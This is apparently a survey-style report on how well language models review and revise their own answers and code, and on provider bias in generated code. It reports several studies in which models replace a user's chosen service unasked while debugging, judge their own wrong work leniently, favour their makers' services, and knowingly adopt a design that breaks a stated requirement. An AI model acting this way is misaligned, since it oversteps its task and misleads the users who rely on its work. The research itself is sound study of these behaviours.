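The effect of a strong first draft is clearest in a single reasoning model, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had it revise its own answers to GSM8K problems and to questions about inferring causes from correlations:

| Test | Accuracy before review | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
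|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal questions | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 points |
| GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | −0.3 points |

Phi reviewed both about equally well. The formula for code review explains the different results. Fixes and regressions cancel when the share of right drafts, a, equals f / (f + r), where f is the share of wrong drafts that review fixes and r is the share of right drafts that it breaks. With the GSM8K rates, they cancel at 91.5%, and Phi's first answers were already slightly more accurate than that. About half of its first attempts at GSM8K hit a length limit, so the rates might change if it could finish its reasoning. In line with the code results, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a separate paper by Li, which found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones do.

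Zhang tested 29 open models in all, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Some gains were large, but a weak first prompt could again explain them. For example, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after revision, but in Tie and colleagues' experiments the same model scored 81.6% on a sample of GSM8K without any review.

### Reviewing compared with answering again

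In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by testing review of an answer against answering again from scratch. They gave five models questions on mathematical reasoning and the order of events. Review was significantly better in one of the ten comparisons, by 1.8 points, and significantly worse in another, by 2.0. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 only before and after review, and both lost about a point or less.

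The models could often detect wrong answers but had more trouble correcting them. On the maths questions, they revised wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Yet even when Tao and colleagues told them that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one in only 41.3% of cases and Llama-3.1-405B in 16.8%. A random guess among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time. Tyen and colleagues' models were given more specific help, the location of the mistake. The tasks and models also differ, but a critique that identifies the mistake, such as "step four leaves out a word", is plainly more useful than being told only that the answer is wrong.

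Unaided review does much better when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logical formulas and asked them to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula was true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them takes only substitution. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any correct answer wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

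Stav and colleagues also compared the effect of review on 23 kinds of question in a reasoning benchmark, averaging the results over five models. Review helped most with zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues (+16.2 points), and did the most harm on movie recommendations (−4.3 points). Gains tended to be larger for the kinds of question that two language models rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

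The models seem to have checked their work in these experiments. If they had only tried again, they would also have lost some of their right answers, and on the formulas this almost never happened. Some of the gain may still come from having a second attempt, since the experiments did not compare review with an independent retry. Some may also come from the review prompt for the formulas, which explained how to check them when the first prompt did not.

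The note to the firm is similar to the formulas in this respect. Every number that the critic needs is on the page.

### Correct critiques that change nothing

A good critique helps only if it leads to a change in the draft. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often good critiques leave the draft unchanged, using 4,181 competition maths problems and one open model, gpt-oss-120b, in every role.

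They compared a pipeline with a group of peers. In the pipeline, a planner broke the problem down, an executor solved it, and a reviewer either approved the answer or sent it back with advice. In the group, three peers discussed a shared answer and could submit it only after all three approved it.

| Measure | Pipeline | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
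| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved at the first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved after retries | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline's reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but two-thirds of its useful critiques had no effect on the next answer. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

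The rules of the two designs explain part of the difference. In the group, a single objection could block an answer, so the peers had to deal with it. In the pipeline, the executor received the critique as separate advice and could ignore it. That freedom is useful when the critique is mistaken, as the 92% for false alarms shows. The coding agents that edited working programs after mistaken complaints would have benefited from more of it.

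Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. When they required the executor to acknowledge each critique, it could do so without changing its answer. Uptake fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. When they instead put the critique directly into the material the executor was working from, final accuracy rose to 86.3%. But uptake was 22.7%, still lower than in the original pipeline, so uptake alone can't explain a design's accuracy. It remains unclear whether the executor missed the critiques or gave more weight to its own reasoning.

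A smaller experiment with Google's Gemma 3 found the same gap in uptake (9.2% in the pipeline and 74.2% in the group), though the overall ranking of the designs changed.

The group also used about 34 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single answer. Yang and colleagues' main comparison did not include a majority vote over independent answers, the low-compute method that had beaten debate in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

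### Training the critic and the reviser together

Developers can also train models to write critiques that lead to better answers. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, did this with pairs of small models, one to write and revise answers and the other to criticise them. Both first learned from critiques and revisions by a more capable model. Each pair then worked through maths problems by drafting an answer, critiquing it and revising it.

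At each stage, the system sampled eight alternatives and scored them. A draft or revision scored well if it matched the known answer. A critique scored well if the reviser tended to reach the right answer after reading it. Training then made the higher-scoring alternatives more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The critic was therefore rewarded for the effect of its critiques on the answer, unlike the critic in Yang and colleagues' pipeline.

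The table gives accuracy on 500 maths problems. "After review" means the majority answer among the first draft and four revisions.

| Base model | Trained? | First answer | After review | Majority of five independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | No | 55.8% | 53.4% | – |
| Ministral-8B | Yes | 58.2% | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 49.2% | 43.2% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 55.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |

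Review hurt the untrained models and helped the trained ones. It also beat a majority vote over the same number of answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection about compute does not apply to this gain. A single Ministral model trained for both jobs improved less, from 57.0% to 59.6%. On olympiad problems, the trained Ministral pair gained only 1.2 points. A large reasoning model may not benefit as much as these small ones did.

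The models require correct answers during training, though not in use. The choice among four equally good email companies has no correct answer to train on, so a critique that questioned the choice of company A would receive no reward.

### A consistent argument from a short list

Suppose the critic catches the mistake in the note, and the reviser recommends company A's standard plan instead. The note is now consistent. The plan covers 1,200 invoices and costs less than a server, so it is the better of the two options. But the note still leaves out companies B, C and D, which are just as good.

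Replacing "company A" with "company B" throughout an argument doesn't affect its logical consistency, which depends only on how the statements fit together. A sound consistency check must therefore pass both versions or neither, so it can't detect that the model writes the version about company A nearly every time.

A critic could also check whether the note omits any reasonable options, but it would need to know about companies that the text doesn't mention. Its instructions might also limit it to narrower checks. In Stav and colleagues' reasoning tests, the prompt told the critic to look for contradictions and to report an error only if it could identify "a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy". That is a sensible guard against regressions, but leaving company B out of the note is not a factual mistake or a logical fallacy.

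Even if the critic adds the other three companies, the reviser still has to pick one. Tao and colleagues found that when models reviewed their reasoning on the maths questions, the revised reasoning tended to be closer to what they typically wrote for the same question. They did not test whether the same is true of recommendations, but if it is, a model that usually picks company A will often return to it after review.

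## Telling right work from wrong, and what an outside check adds

The contest problems and the note about invoices each fit on a page or two. Much everyday programming involves changing a larger program, and each change has to work with the existing code. If the firm likes its invoice script, it might next ask the agent to add discounts, then reminders to late payers, then a second currency. A mistake in the code for the first request can cause problems in the later ones unless someone catches it.

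*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request is for a change that the project's developers once made, and hidden tests based on the developers' own tests check the result. The agent starts each request in a new conversation, working on the code it left after the previous request, and never learns whether it passed.

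Ten current models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but finished only 51% of twenty-request chains with every test passing. Small failure rates compound over a chain. If each request succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. The agent got through all twenty requests without a failure in about 39% of attempts, and in the remaining successes it repaired its mistakes before the end.

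An unnoticed mistake also makes the next request harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the requests that came after one of its own mistakes, but only 5.6% of the same requests when it started from the developers' code. When the earlier code had passed its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', so the gap was not because agents write code that is hard to build on.

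The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions. Submissions that followed a passing test run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, barely less than the 8.6% for all submissions. The agents mostly tested the code they had written, which doesn't help if they misread the request.

### Ten models as reviewers

To test whether a critic could catch these mistakes, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a right implementation of the same request by the same model, which gave 2,180 items. Every model then accepted or rejected each item without knowing which model had written it. Because of the pairing, a reviewer couldn't score well just by rejecting work on difficult requests or work by weak models. Reviewers could write and run their own tests but could not see the hidden ones.

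A reviewer can catch every mistake by rejecting everything, so a fair score has to count both kinds of error. **Youden's J** does this:

J = share of wrong work rejected + share of right work accepted − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that rejects a share q of all work at random has J = q + (1 − q) − 1 = 0, however strict it is.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten. It rejected 23.0% of the wrong implementations and accepted 92.2% of the right ones, so its J was 0.230 + 0.922 − 1 = 0.152. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong implementations but accepted only 41.6% of the right ones, so its J was 0.596 + 0.416 − 1 = 0.012.

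| Reviewer | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the right work.

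Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 100 are wrong. At these rates, Opus 5.5 would reject 23 wrong changes and 70 right ones, so one rejection in four would be justified. GPT-6 Astra would reject 60 wrong changes and 526 right ones. Only one in ten of its rejections would be justified, which is what one would get by picking changes at random. (The rates come from requests that the author sometimes got wrong, so reviewers may do better on easier work.)

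The wording of the prompt can also make a reviewer stricter. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had GPT-4o judge short Python programs. When they asked it to explain its verdicts, it accepted no buggy programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184. Farrag repeated the study with newer models and found that some of the original tests had never run. With corrected labels, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the share of correct code rejected only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

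The three strict reviewers in BOBA-Bench were much more lenient with their own work, even though nothing identified the author. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They were also less likely to reject a correct implementation if it was their own. They may have misread the requests in the same way when writing and when reviewing, but they could also favour code in their own style.

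Being able to run tests hardly improved reviewers' verdicts, for much the same reason, even in the 94% to 98% of reviews where they wrote tests that ran. Opus 5.5 had the best result of any reviewer, with tests that failed the wrong implementation and passed the correct one in 12.8% of pairs.

Some of the work marked wrong may have been right, because a hidden test can require more than the request asks for. Among 4,787 failed requests, a model judge that reran the doubtful cases attributed the failure to the test in 795, or 17%. If the same share of the implementations marked wrong in the review experiment were right, and reviewers treated them like other right work, the measured J would be 83% of the true J. Correcting for this would raise Opus 5.5's J from 0.15 to about 0.18, which is still poor.

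A second experiment had somewhat better results. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collected 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but stronger tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort and could run their own tests. Across all 810 reviews, the models accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the right ones, which gives a J of 0.33.

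Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort. When the models rejected a wrong change, they usually named the defect that the failing test had detected. But for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the test checked. Without those 32, the evidence that more effort helps was no longer statistically convincing.

### Why contest programs are easier to review

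These poor results seem hard to reconcile with Xiang and colleagues' finding that Claude repaired most of Codex's failed programs on contest problems. The best explanation is probably re-solving, the effect Ning and colleagues measured. A reviewer that can write its own solution doesn't need to judge whether the draft was right.

The BOBA-Bench reviewers could probably have written correct changes for many of the requests too. But they had to decide whether someone else's change was correct, and two correct changes to a repository can differ in almost every line. This is an interpretation, since neither experiment had the same reviewers both judge and rewrite the same work.

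A change inside a repository can also be wrong for reasons that the request doesn't mention. The most common first failure in a chain, at 44%, was breaking something that already worked. In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (labels that programmers attach to a function), two of which could each register a command on its own. The next request asked for the three to work together. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 saw that the feature was only one commit old, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned it so that neither of those two worked alone. The new tests passed, but two of the old ones failed. A reviewer who compared the redesign with the latest request would have found nothing wrong.

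Having to give a verdict explains only part of the difficulty. When Farrag's reviewers were asked for a verdict alone, they accepted only 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, for a J of 0.95. Those programs were short and self-contained, and the bugs were mostly planted. The mistakes in BOBA-Bench had already escaped an agent that was testing its own work, so the easy ones were gone before any review began.

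Self-review can also fail on repository tasks because the agent may have already considered the fault and accepted it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to repair the failed fields of a record "while preserving structured fields". It first thought of a design that did so, then chose one that could overwrite good fields, reasoning that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". If the agent reviews its plan with that reasoning still in its context, it will probably accept the design again.

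On 113 large programming tasks, three established methods of self-correction raised the success rate of a small GPT-5.6 model from 44.3% to at most 46.2%. Wang and Zhang instead had the agent advise the people who wrote the task. Before writing any code, the agent had to list each requirement it had decided to handle differently and recheck it against the task. This raised the success rate to 50.2%. The gain disappeared when they asked for the same list without the advisory role, but that comparison rests on one run and a difference of about seven tasks.

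### One message from outside

Cuadron and Gupta next gave the agents a reliable verdict, which the reviewers couldn't supply. Whenever a hidden test failed after one of the first 19 requests in a chain, the agent received that request again in a new conversation, with a message that external verification had failed. The message did not include which test had failed or why. The agent had one chance to repair the code before the next request.

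When agents received the outside check's verdict, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could be chance. In separate runs, agents given the same broken code in a new conversation without the verdict did no better, so the verdict must have produced the gain. After a successful repair, agents failed the next request about as rarely as they did after work that had passed the first time.

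The answer key gave the same kind of help in Huang and colleagues' reasoning experiments. But a repository has no short list of remaining answers to guess from, so luck is a much less likely explanation here.

With repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent came back to the code with no memory of writing it. The repair rounds also added 47 to 294 model calls per chain, depending on the model. Running the hidden tests cost an estimated tenth of a cent and took about 16 seconds per check, not counting the work of writing them.

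Agents made better use of the verdict when it included the names of the failing tests. The table gives the share of mistakes that agents repaired.

| Model | Conversation | "Failed", once | "Failed", repeated | Failing tests named, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Same | 30.0% | 53.9% (8 rounds) | 46.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Same | 29.5% | 58.7% (8 rounds) | 46.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | New | 16.8% | 28.8% (4 rounds) | 44.5% |
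| GPT-6.1 | New | 12.6% | 14.4% (4 rounds) | 37.1% |

For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, which continued the conversation in which they had made the mistake, one message with the test names led to about as many repairs as three without. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which started afresh, repaired fewer mistakes even after four messages without names than after one with them. An agent told only that it failed has to guess which of its assumptions about the code is wrong, and it may recheck the same ones each time without finding the mistake. A test name at least shows it where to look. However, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 also broke a passing test in about 12% of the rounds with names, compared with 7% and 5% of those without, because they changed more code.

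A reliable verdict would also help a developer choose among several attempts. On average, at least one of eight attempts completed the chain 71% of the time, but someone still has to identify the successful attempt.

### When the alarm is false

Few checks are as reliable as BOBA-Bench's hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of occasional wrong verdicts by running 100 chains in which they also rejected some correct work at random. Each chain was one long conversation and counted as complete only if every request passed, either at first or after a repair.

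| Model | No check | No false alarms | 10% of right work rejected | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 60% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 64% | 64% | 61% | 53% |

Occasional false alarms did little harm, but at a rate of 50% they wiped out most of the gain and used about a third of all model calls. The agents almost never resubmitted their work unchanged after a false alarm. GPT-5.6 did so in only 1.4% of cases. In 97.2% it changed the code and the code still passed, and in the other 1.4% its changes broke the code.

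False alarms did more damage when the agent had to respond in a new conversation. When the check rejected one in ten correct submissions, between 3.5% and 11.4% of the false alarms led to a broken test, depending on the model. When it rejected half of them, Opus 5.5 completed 67% of chains, about the same as the 69% with no check and well below the 76% with a perfect one.

These figures suggest that a model reviewer would achieve little if it replaced the hidden tests. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of right work, the highest false-alarm rate in the experiment, and still missed 40% of the mistakes. Opus 5.5 would raise few false alarms but would report less than a quarter of the mistakes, so if the benefit is proportional to the share of mistakes reported, the average gain would shrink from 8 points to about 2. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody ran the chains with a model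 reviewer.

### Any adequate provider passes

A functional test checks what a program does. The three-customer test of the invoice script has a J of 1 for detecting the skipped customer, but it passes the corrected script no matter which company delivers the emails.

The test cannot distinguish scripts that use company A from scripts that use the others. It would reject none of the first group and accept all of the second, so J = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Adding more customers, currencies or edge cases would not help, because all four companies deliver the invoices correctly. The agent therefore never receives a message that verification failed, however often it chooses company A.

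A test can detect a provider that breaks one of the firm's requirements, such as keeping data in the European Union, but any provider that meets the requirement passes.

Tests can favour one provider by accident. Shen and colleagues changed seven labels from wrong to right because the failing test checked a detail of the official solution, such as the name of a helper function, that the request did not specify. Cuadron and Gupta dropped 14 chains because a hidden test depended on how the developers had written an earlier part of the code. The choice of a provider's software library is the same sort of detail. If the agent writes the invoice script with company A's library and then writes tests that check for calls to that library, a script that uses company B will fail even though every customer gets an invoice.

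## Preference for certain providers in generated code

**Provider bias** is a model's tendency to choose certain companies' services when others would work equally well. Tests can't reveal it, so researchers have to count providers across many programs. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the first large count in *The Invisible Hand*, using seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

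They collected 30 scenarios in which a program normally relies on an outside service, such as speech recognition, payments or sending email, and found at least five suitable services for each. From these they built 17,014 prompts for six coding tasks. One task was to write a program from scratch. In the other five, the prompt supplied a program that already used a particular service, and the model had to debug it, translate it from Python to Java, add unit tests, add a feature or remove dead code.

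The researchers labeled the provider in each of 591,083 usable responses, mostly by searching for library names and web addresses. Two of them checked 10,000 of these labels by hand and reported no mistakes. The researchers did not test whether the programs worked.

### How concentrated the choices are

For programs written from scratch, Zhang and colleagues used the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. Put the n providers in order from least to most used, and let xᵢ be the number of programs that use provider i. Then:

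GI = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

Suppose 100 firms ask for the invoice script, and the four companies appear in 2, 3, 5 and 90 of the scripts, with company A in the 90. For n = 4 the multipliers are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so:

GI = (−3 × 2 − 1 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 90) / (4 × 100) = 266 / 400 = 0.665

An even split would give an index of 0. If all 100 scripts used company A, the index would be 300/400 = 0.75. The maximum for n providers is (n − 1)/n, so an index of 0.7 is close to the maximum for four providers but not for twenty.

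The median index in the experiment was 0.80, which a model can score without choosing one company almost every time. A model that divides its choices evenly among k of the n providers and ignores the rest scores 1 − k/n, so one that uses four of twenty providers equally often scores 0.80. The total n was probably large in many scenarios, since it counted every provider that any of the seven models had used in that scenario.

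In some scenarios, nearly all the programs used one company's services. DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, which gave an index of 0.94. Across all seven models, Google's share was 78.7% for speech recognition and 89.8% for translation.

The email scenario is harder to interpret. GPT-4o's index of 0.85 suggests far more bias than Llama 3.1's 0.55, but 80.4% of GPT-4o's programs used SMTP, the open standard for sending mail, which works with many companies' servers. A firm that might want to change its email provider later might prefer GPT-4o's code.

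The index measures how concentrated the choices are, not what the right distribution would be. The invoice scripts would score 0.665 whether company A was the best of the four or the worst. The prompt's wording may also have affected the choices, because it called for "open-source services" even in scenarios such as cloud hosting, where the main providers are commercial.

### Debugging that changes the provider

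Zhang and colleagues began the project after one of them had trouble with a program for controlling smart-home devices by voice. The program used DragonFly, an open-source framework, with speech engines that the researcher's organisation could use for free. Some lines were missing, so the researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to "review and debug" it. Gemini rewrote the program and replaced DragonFly with Google Speech Recognition, a paid service that the researcher had not mentioned. Given the same prompt, GPT-3.5 added the missing lines and kept DragonFly.

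A model may also switch a program to a service from a company other than the model's maker. When a program that used IBM's translation service failed because it was missing one line of login code, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced IBM's service with Google's.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues defined the modification ratio:

MR = (responses that replaced the user's provider / all responses to prompts with code) × 100%

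The models replaced the provider in 11,582 of 571,057 responses, or 2.0%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacements were most common in translation and debugging tasks, which often involve restructuring the program. When the models only had to add tests or a feature, the rate was 0.3%.

A model asked to review and debug a program acts as a critic that can rewrite the draft, so it can introduce provider bias into a program that had none. For example, if a firm's programmer wrote an invoice script that uses company B's service, a reviewing model might fix a faulty loop but also switch the script to company A's service.

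People often miss such changes. Zhang and colleagues showed altered programs to 50 people with experience in software or research, who judged the responses acceptable in 87% of their votes. After the researchers pointed out the change in the DragonFly case, 66% considered it unnecessary.

Repairs can also bring back a model's default choices after a person has tried to rule them out. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes research agents that had instructions and documentation for specific libraries. When an experiment failed, the agents often attributed the failure to the library imports and went back to the versions from their training data.

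However, replacements probably add little to the overall skew. Google was the most common new provider but received only 14.9% of the replacements, so about three responses in a thousand moved a program to Google. Some other replacements swapped a paid service for a free Python library. The new providers also did not correlate significantly with the ones the models favoured when writing from scratch.

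In the other 98% of responses, the models kept the provider they were given. The experiments with null drafts had suggested that a reviewer tends to preserve the draft's design, and the same tendency appears here in the choice of company. The researchers had prepared programs for every service in each scenario, and the models tended to keep less popular companies too, though they replaced some more often than others. Models replaced Vercel in 16% of the programs that used it, but never replaced Twilio or MongoDB, each of which appeared in more than 4,000 cases. If critics in a pipeline behave the same way, the final script will usually use the company the generator preferred.

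### Asking the model to be fair

Zhang and colleagues tested seven extra instructions that a user might add to reduce the bias. To save money, they used only 20 prompts for new programs and 200 with existing code. They aimed to take half of those 200 from cases where a model had already replaced the provider, which is why the models replaced it in about 30% of responses even without an extra instruction. The table averages the results for the seven models.

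| Extra instruction | Gini index, new programs | Provider replaced, existing programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 29.9% |
| Think step by step | 0.87 | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 0.87 | 41.3% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 0.87 | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 0.87 | 43.7% |
| Write five versions using different services | 0.76 | – |
| Do not change the service | – | 19.9% |
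| Use this named service from this provider | – | 10.0% |

Requests for fairness did not lower the index and were associated with more replacements. The mention of fairness may not be the cause, since an instruction to answer quickly had the same effect.

Asking for five versions lowered the index by about 0.10. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a provider that appears in only one of the five versions can have at most a fifth of the total. The user also pays to generate five programs and still has to choose one.

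Naming the service to keep prevented the most replacements, but the user must already have chosen a provider. The firm that wanted the invoice script had no preference. A company with a settled policy could put it in the configuration file that its coding agents read before they work. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a plan to test whether preferences or prohibitions in such files change the libraries that agents adopt, but gives no results.

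### Models and their makers' services

Concentration persists in newer models. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested 13 of them, including GPT-5.4, on 20 scenarios in which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies offer comparable services. When the models wrote single programs, their average Gini index, normalised for the number of providers, was between 0.69 and 0.83. (Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than the ones in this test.)

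The main aim was to find out whether models favour their own makers. A raw count can't answer this, because a Google model might use Google's services for the same reasons as any other model. Catal and colleagues therefore used three models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have no known ties to the companies in the benchmark, as a baseline:

excess = share of programs using the maker's services − average share for the three baseline models

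Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 47.0% of its programs, an excess of 18.8 percentage points over the baseline models' average of 28.2%. Catal and colleagues also had models build a ten-file project as agents, and measured the excess in the four files that matched the single programs.

| Model | Maker's services | Excess, single programs | Excess, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
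| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft and OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft and OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | – |

Many models therefore prefer their maker's services, but not all do. Nova-2 Lite used Amazon's services much less often than the baseline models did. Catal and colleagues don't know why working as an agent increases the preference. Project size accounts for only part of the increase, since Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google's services in 79.0% of the relevant files as an agent but in 43.2% when it wrote the same ten files in one response.

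Concentration on a few providers and preference for the model's own maker are also separate problems. Across the ten models whose makers had ties to the benchmark, the two were almost exactly uncorrelated in single programs. Qwen 3.6 Plus had one of the highest normalised Gini indices, 0.82, but showed no preference for its maker, Alibaba. A critic from a company that sells no cloud services could still strongly favour some cloud providers over others.

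Showing the models a list of suitable services, with a note that the order was arbitrary, did not reliably reduce the excess. With the list, Gemini 2.5 Flash's excess in single programs fell from 30.9 points to −3.5, but Nova Pro's rose from 4.9 to 16.8. When Gemini 2.5 Flash worked as an agent, its excess was still 39.1 points with the list.

An early choice of provider also affected later ones. Each project included four files for jobs that didn't depend on that choice, such as translating a message after another file had delivered it. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, Google's share of these later files was 90.3%.

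Catal and colleagues then supplied the first file themselves to control which provider it used. Three models followed the supplied provider in 84.7% of the remaining files for the main job. In the files for separate jobs, they followed it in 78.2% of cases when it was their own maker and 50.3% when it was a competitor. The models were writing new files rather than reviewing old ones, but existing code again strongly influenced which company they chose, and more so when it matched their own preference.

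### Choosing among ready-made tools

An agent may reach a service by calling a ready-made tool instead of writing code. It picks the tool from a list of names, descriptions and input fields. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for jobs like weather forecasts and translation, and gave seven models 100 requests per group. They repeated each request with the list in five orders, so that every tool came first once.

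They measured bias as the distance from an even split. If Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to tool i, and there are K tools, then:

bias = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Bias towards particular tools is measured here as the fraction of choices that would have to move to another tool to make the split even. For the hundred invoice scripts it would be ½ × (0.23 + 0.22 + 0.20 + 0.65) = 0.65, so 65 scripts would have to switch provider. Across the seven models, this bias averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. A similar measure for positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Shuffling the list can spread the effect of position evenly over the tools, but it doesn't remove a preference for one of them. Rewording the instructions changed which tools a model favoured, but its choices were still uneven.

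Small details of a tool's interface can matter more than its name. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets of tools that differed in only one respect. In one comparison, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. The models chose a tool that used "recipient_id" over one that used "to" 1% to 10% of the time. They chose a tool that used "receiver" over one that used "to" 35% to 51% of the time, close to an even split. Changing the name of the tool's server had weaker and less consistent effects.

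Avoiding "recipient_id" was somewhat reasonable, because the name suggests an account number and the request contains an email address. But both tools would have sent the email. Company B could lose nearly all its business from agents because a programmer there happened to choose that field name.

An explicit requirement overrode these preferences. When a request included a person to copy in and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second.

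Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy in which a small model filters out the tools that can't do the job, and ordinary software then picks one of the rest at random. In their tests, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable ones. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's choices became close to even, though it still underused one weather tool.

Picking one of the four companies at random would remove the bias from the invoice script if the companies were equal. But if company A were more reliable than the others, a random pick would send three-quarters of the firms to a worse provider.

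### Libraries and home-made code

Models also favour certain libraries, which are collections of ready-made code that are often free. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 525 Python tasks without naming a library. NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a task can have more than one good solution, but each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks.

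The researchers also asked the models to rank the best libraries and languages for several projects. The rankings only weakly predicted what the models used when they wrote the code. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result for providers, with a significant positive correlation between ranking and use in only 8.1% of cases. A model's stated preference for an email company is therefore a poor measure of how often its scripts use that company.

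Agents rarely get to make this choice in existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects. Only 1.3% added an outside package that the project did not already use. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, far more than models use in isolated tasks. This variety may come mostly from the projects, which have different needs and have often already settled on their libraries, so it doesn't show that agents choose evenly among equivalent options. Provider bias is likely to matter most in new projects like the invoice script.

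A model can also be biased against all outside providers. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools. Custom-built solutions were the most common answer overall and appeared in 12 of the 20 categories. For example, when asked to add switches for turning features on and off, Claude Code wrote its own system instead of recommending a company that sells one.

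### Does market share explain it?

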